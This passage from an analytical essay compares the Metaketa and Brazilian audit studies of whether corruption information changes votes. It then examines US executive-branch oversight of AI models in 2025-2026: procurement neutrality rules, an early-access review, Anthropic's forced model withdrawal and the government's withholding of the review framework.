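The Metaketa experiments tested more directly whether information changes votes. Thad Dunning and other political scientists coordinated them and published the combined results in 2019. In six completed studies in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, teams gave randomly chosen voters information about politicians' performance shortly before an election. The teams agreed on how to combine the results before they saw the data, which made it harder to pick out the most striking ones.

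On average, the information had no clear effect on whom people voted for or whether they voted. Voters who received better news than they had expected didn't change their votes much, and neither did those who received worse news, so the average result wasn't caused by rewards for good politicians cancelling out punishment for bad ones.

In the Brazilian study, voters in the state of Pernambuco received flyers telling them whether official auditors had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts. Even flyers reporting a rejection had no clear effect on the vote, which makes the difference from Ferraz and Finan's results especially puzzling.

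The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Ferraz and Finan didn't find a clear average effect either. The results differ on what voters do when they learn something bad about a politician. Ferraz and Finan's evidence that voters punish the politician comes from a few hundred towns and depends partly on their choice of analysis, so chance may explain some of the difference.

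### Timing, publicity and punishment

Timing is another possible explanation. Brazil's federal government published some of its reports more than a year before the 2004 election, which gave journalists time to investigate and opposition parties time to find a stronger candidate. A flyer that arrives in the last weeks of a campaign doesn't leave enough time for either. But when Ferraz and Finan examined towns audited just before the election, they found no clear difference in the effect. This weakens the timing explanation but doesn't rule it out, because their sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

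Publicity could matter more. A voter who reads a flyer at home doesn't know whether the neighbours have seen it, and may not want to abandon a mayor who is likely to win anyway. When a radio host discusses stolen school money all week, listeners know that others have heard about it. Rival candidates can repeat the story, whereas a single flyer from researchers is easy to forget. This explanation fits the results from towns with radio stations, but those towns may have differed in other ways.

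Unlike the flyers, the audits could also lead to prosecution. Federal auditors could pass evidence to prosecutors, so a mayor might face charges whatever the voters thought. This could explain why corruption fell even if voters usually ignore information about it. It doesn't explain why corrupt mayors seem to have lost votes in 2004, unless voters took the reports more seriously because they expected charges to follow. Neither set of studies tested this.

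Comparing the Brazilian audits with the Metaketa experiments can't settle which explanation is right, because the two differed in timing, publicity and the threat of punishment. Researchers couldn't reasonably hide evidence of theft from prosecutors to test the effect of that threat. But they could pay for extra radio coverage of audit reports in randomly chosen towns, early in the campaign in some and late in others. If corrupt mayors lost more votes after early coverage than after late coverage, timing would matter. If they lost more votes in both groups of towns than in towns with the usual publicity, radio would probably have the effect that Ferraz and Finan attribute to it.

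## AI disclosure to the executive branch in the United States

The United States has competitive elections and independent courts, but its executive branch has begun to collect nonpublic information about AI models. This makes it a rough test of whether the type of regime or the recipient of the information matters more. American companies should give way to officials much as Chinese companies do if the recipient matters more, while courts, legislators, journalists or voters should limit what officials can do if the regime does. The test is rough because it covers one country over a short period, and because American officials have mostly asked about bias and hacking, while China's internet regulator concentrates on political speech.

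### Neutrality as a condition of sale

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that sets two principles for the large language models federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order covers only what the government buys, so a company can sell a different model to everyone else.

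*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gives agencies instructions for applying the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy. Agencies must ask every vendor for its rules on acceptable use, a summary of how the model works and was tested, guides for users, and a way for users to report biased answers.

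An agency can ask for more if it needs to, for example because the public will use the model. It can request the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with another government's rules, which would include changes to pass China's filing tests. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable.

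The agency that buys a model decides whether the model complies. Unlike China's 2025 standard, Vought's memo sets no sample sizes or pass marks, so two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same model. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default and charge the vendor for removing the model. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers to include the principles in all new orders for language models. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it.

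The government argues that ideological training makes models inaccurate. The order's best example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. An agency that uses a model for research has good reason to ask about hidden instructions that could cause such mistakes. Vendors also have some freedom, because they can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the judgments they built in.

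Critics reply that the order is itself political. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts the order with President Biden's emphasis on preventing discrimination by AI. The order names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it opposes. Vought's restatement of the principle does not name that ideology. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models and encouraged all American companies to reject it, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

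Suppose a housing official asks a model why home ownership differs between racial groups, and it cites research on discriminatory lending. One agency might consider this answer truthful and another might consider it ideological. A vendor that can't predict which view will prevail may train its model to say as little as possible about race. The written principles support the government's case reasonably well, but the lack of a fixed test allows for the pressure that critics fear.

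Neither side's argument shows whether the order has changed models' answers. Researchers could test this by asking the same political questions of models released before and after July 2025, and comparing models from companies that sell to the government with models from companies that don't. If only the government suppliers' models changed, that would suggest the order caused the change.

### Early access and a forced withdrawal

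The second order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026, concerns models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

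The public may wait longer than 30 days because it usually gets a model after those partners do. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* adds that an earlier proposal would have allowed 90 days. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing for records about the policy. Its *Complaint* (2026) says that the worldwide suspension came within 90 minutes of the directive, and that the government had never before used this authority to control access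 to an AI model.

Anthropic publicly disagreed. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reports that the company said the government was worried about a narrow way around the models' safeguards, which had revealed only minor, already known software flaws. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. Access returned on 1 July.

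While the controls were still in force, OpenAI limited access to its own new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default, according to the consultancy RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

### Voluntary rules and licensing in practice

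*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. Conner points out that the executive now sets the standard for a model, helps decide who can use it early and influences when the public gets it. A developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic may treat a request from the executive as an order.

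Conner's think tank often opposes Trump, but some of the president's usual allies agree with Conner. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the June order as an involuntary approval system presented as voluntary.

A rough calculation shows why a company might comply. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day, and the government asks for a 12-day delay, which would cost $60 million. If the company refuses, it risks a forced withdrawal. An 18-day withdrawal, like Anthropic's, would cost $90 million, so refusing is cheaper unless the chance of punishment is above two-thirds. But on 26 June, when OpenAI announced its limited release, nobody outside the government could know how long Anthropic's models would be unavailable. If the company fears losing six months of sales, or about $900 million, a 7% chance is enough to make it wait.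 (The revenue is invented, and a limited release would still earn something.)

Calling this a licence is also disputable. The public evidence is mainly one forced withdrawal and one request that a company accepted, both within a month. The government may have had good reasons for both. Conner accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos too, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Transformer objects that this system is arbitrary and that the government intervenes after release.

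The clearest evidence of how voluntary the framework is would come from a developer that released a qualifying model without taking part in the review. The framework would look voluntary if the government took no action in response, but much more like licensing if officials restricted the model without a specific security reason.

Conner also worries that officials could combine the two orders' aims and secretly demand changes to a model's political answers before allowing its release. He gives no evidence that this has happened, but it would be a serious danger, because blocking a release would also deprive the company of its private customers, whom the neutrality order lets it keep.

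### A framework that the public can't read

The administration finished the framework for early access by its August deadline but did not publish it. An official reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would know the details. According to Alina Maria Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

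Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people ask for federal records, and sued on 1 September. It is asking for the procedure, the participants and the legal basis, but not the classified threshold. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) says the most advanced models should undergo rigorous safety tests.

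The government soon released 132 pages. Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

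The government had to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list. It gives outsiders a few facts about the system. The table shows who has each kind of information under the two orders.

| Information | Who has it | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' answers about neutrality | The agency buying the model | Whatever the vendor or agency publishes |
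| The threshold for early review | The NSA and other agencies, and developers when officials share it | Nothing, because it is classified |
| The early-access framework | The government and participating companies | Its title, date and length (seven pages) |
| The trusted partners | The government and the AI companies | The number and dates of the records that identify them |

The records identifying trusted partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials began approving early users more than a month before they finished the framework. The government cited a draft executive order from May as the system's legal authority, and it is withholding that draft too.

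Some secrecy is reasonable. The government says the partners' names come from companies' confidential customer lists, and a published threshold could help a developer stay just below it. But these reasons don't obviously apply to the procedure itself. The government also claims that disclosure could gravely damage national security, which is hard to reconcile with the official's comment that the framework was unclassified.

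China discloses more than the United States about how its government reviews AI. It publishes the standard that companies use to prepare for filing, including the pass marks, and a list of the services it has approved. The US government publishes neither the rules of its review nor a list of the models it has reviewed.

### What the American checks have achieved

Companies seem to have given way largely because of who received the information. In both the United States and China, officials can delay a valuable product, and a company gains little by fighting them while its competitors release theirs. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that American reviews could come to resemble China's, because a government that controls product releases can extract concessions. The type of regime better explains why outsiders know about the disputes and why people can try to change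 the system.

Anthropic and OpenAI both criticised the government under their own names, whereas the Chinese lawyers who described filing to Bit Wise stayed anonymous. But both companies complied first, and the controls on Anthropic ended after it had worked with the Commerce Department, so there is no clear sign that the criticism helped. Objecting may also hurt a company. The Defense Department has been fighting in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and critics suspect that the export controls were partly retaliation. The government's stated reason was national security, and the public evidence doesn't show which motive mattered.

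Journalists have done more to reveal the system than to change it. They reported the limits on GPT-5.6 before OpenAI confirmed them, and learned that the framework was complete although officials would not describe it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished.

Some lawyers expected courts to be the fastest check. After the June order, Just Security predicted that judges would immediately stop any mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. But a company that agrees to a request has no formal permit rule to challenge. The Commerce Department also lifted its controls on Anthropic within three weeks, which left courts little time to decide whether they were lawful. Protect Democracy's lawsuit produced the 132 pages and the list of withheld records, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on whether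 the government can withhold the rest.

A victory for Protect Democracy would make the framework public but wouldn't decide whether it is legal. The Dutch court that heard the SyRI case, by contrast, could set aside the law behind the system. Both of Trump's orders also state that they create no rights enforceable against the government, so an excluded company would have to sue under another law.

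Congress has more power than it has used. Several senators wrote to ask about the framework, and members introduced two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Conner called for hearings after the August recess, and by October was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which models the framework covers and who can read it. A related programme for sharing information about software flaws relies on temporary legal protections for companies, which the administration wants Congress to renew. An official said the programme would be "fundamentally challenged" if they lapsed. Legislators could demand to see the programme's terms before renewing the protections.

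Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump campaigned on repealing it and did so after taking office in 2025. A later president could end the early-access framework in the same way, but voters have little information on which to judge it. Four days before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the government refused to release the framework's text.
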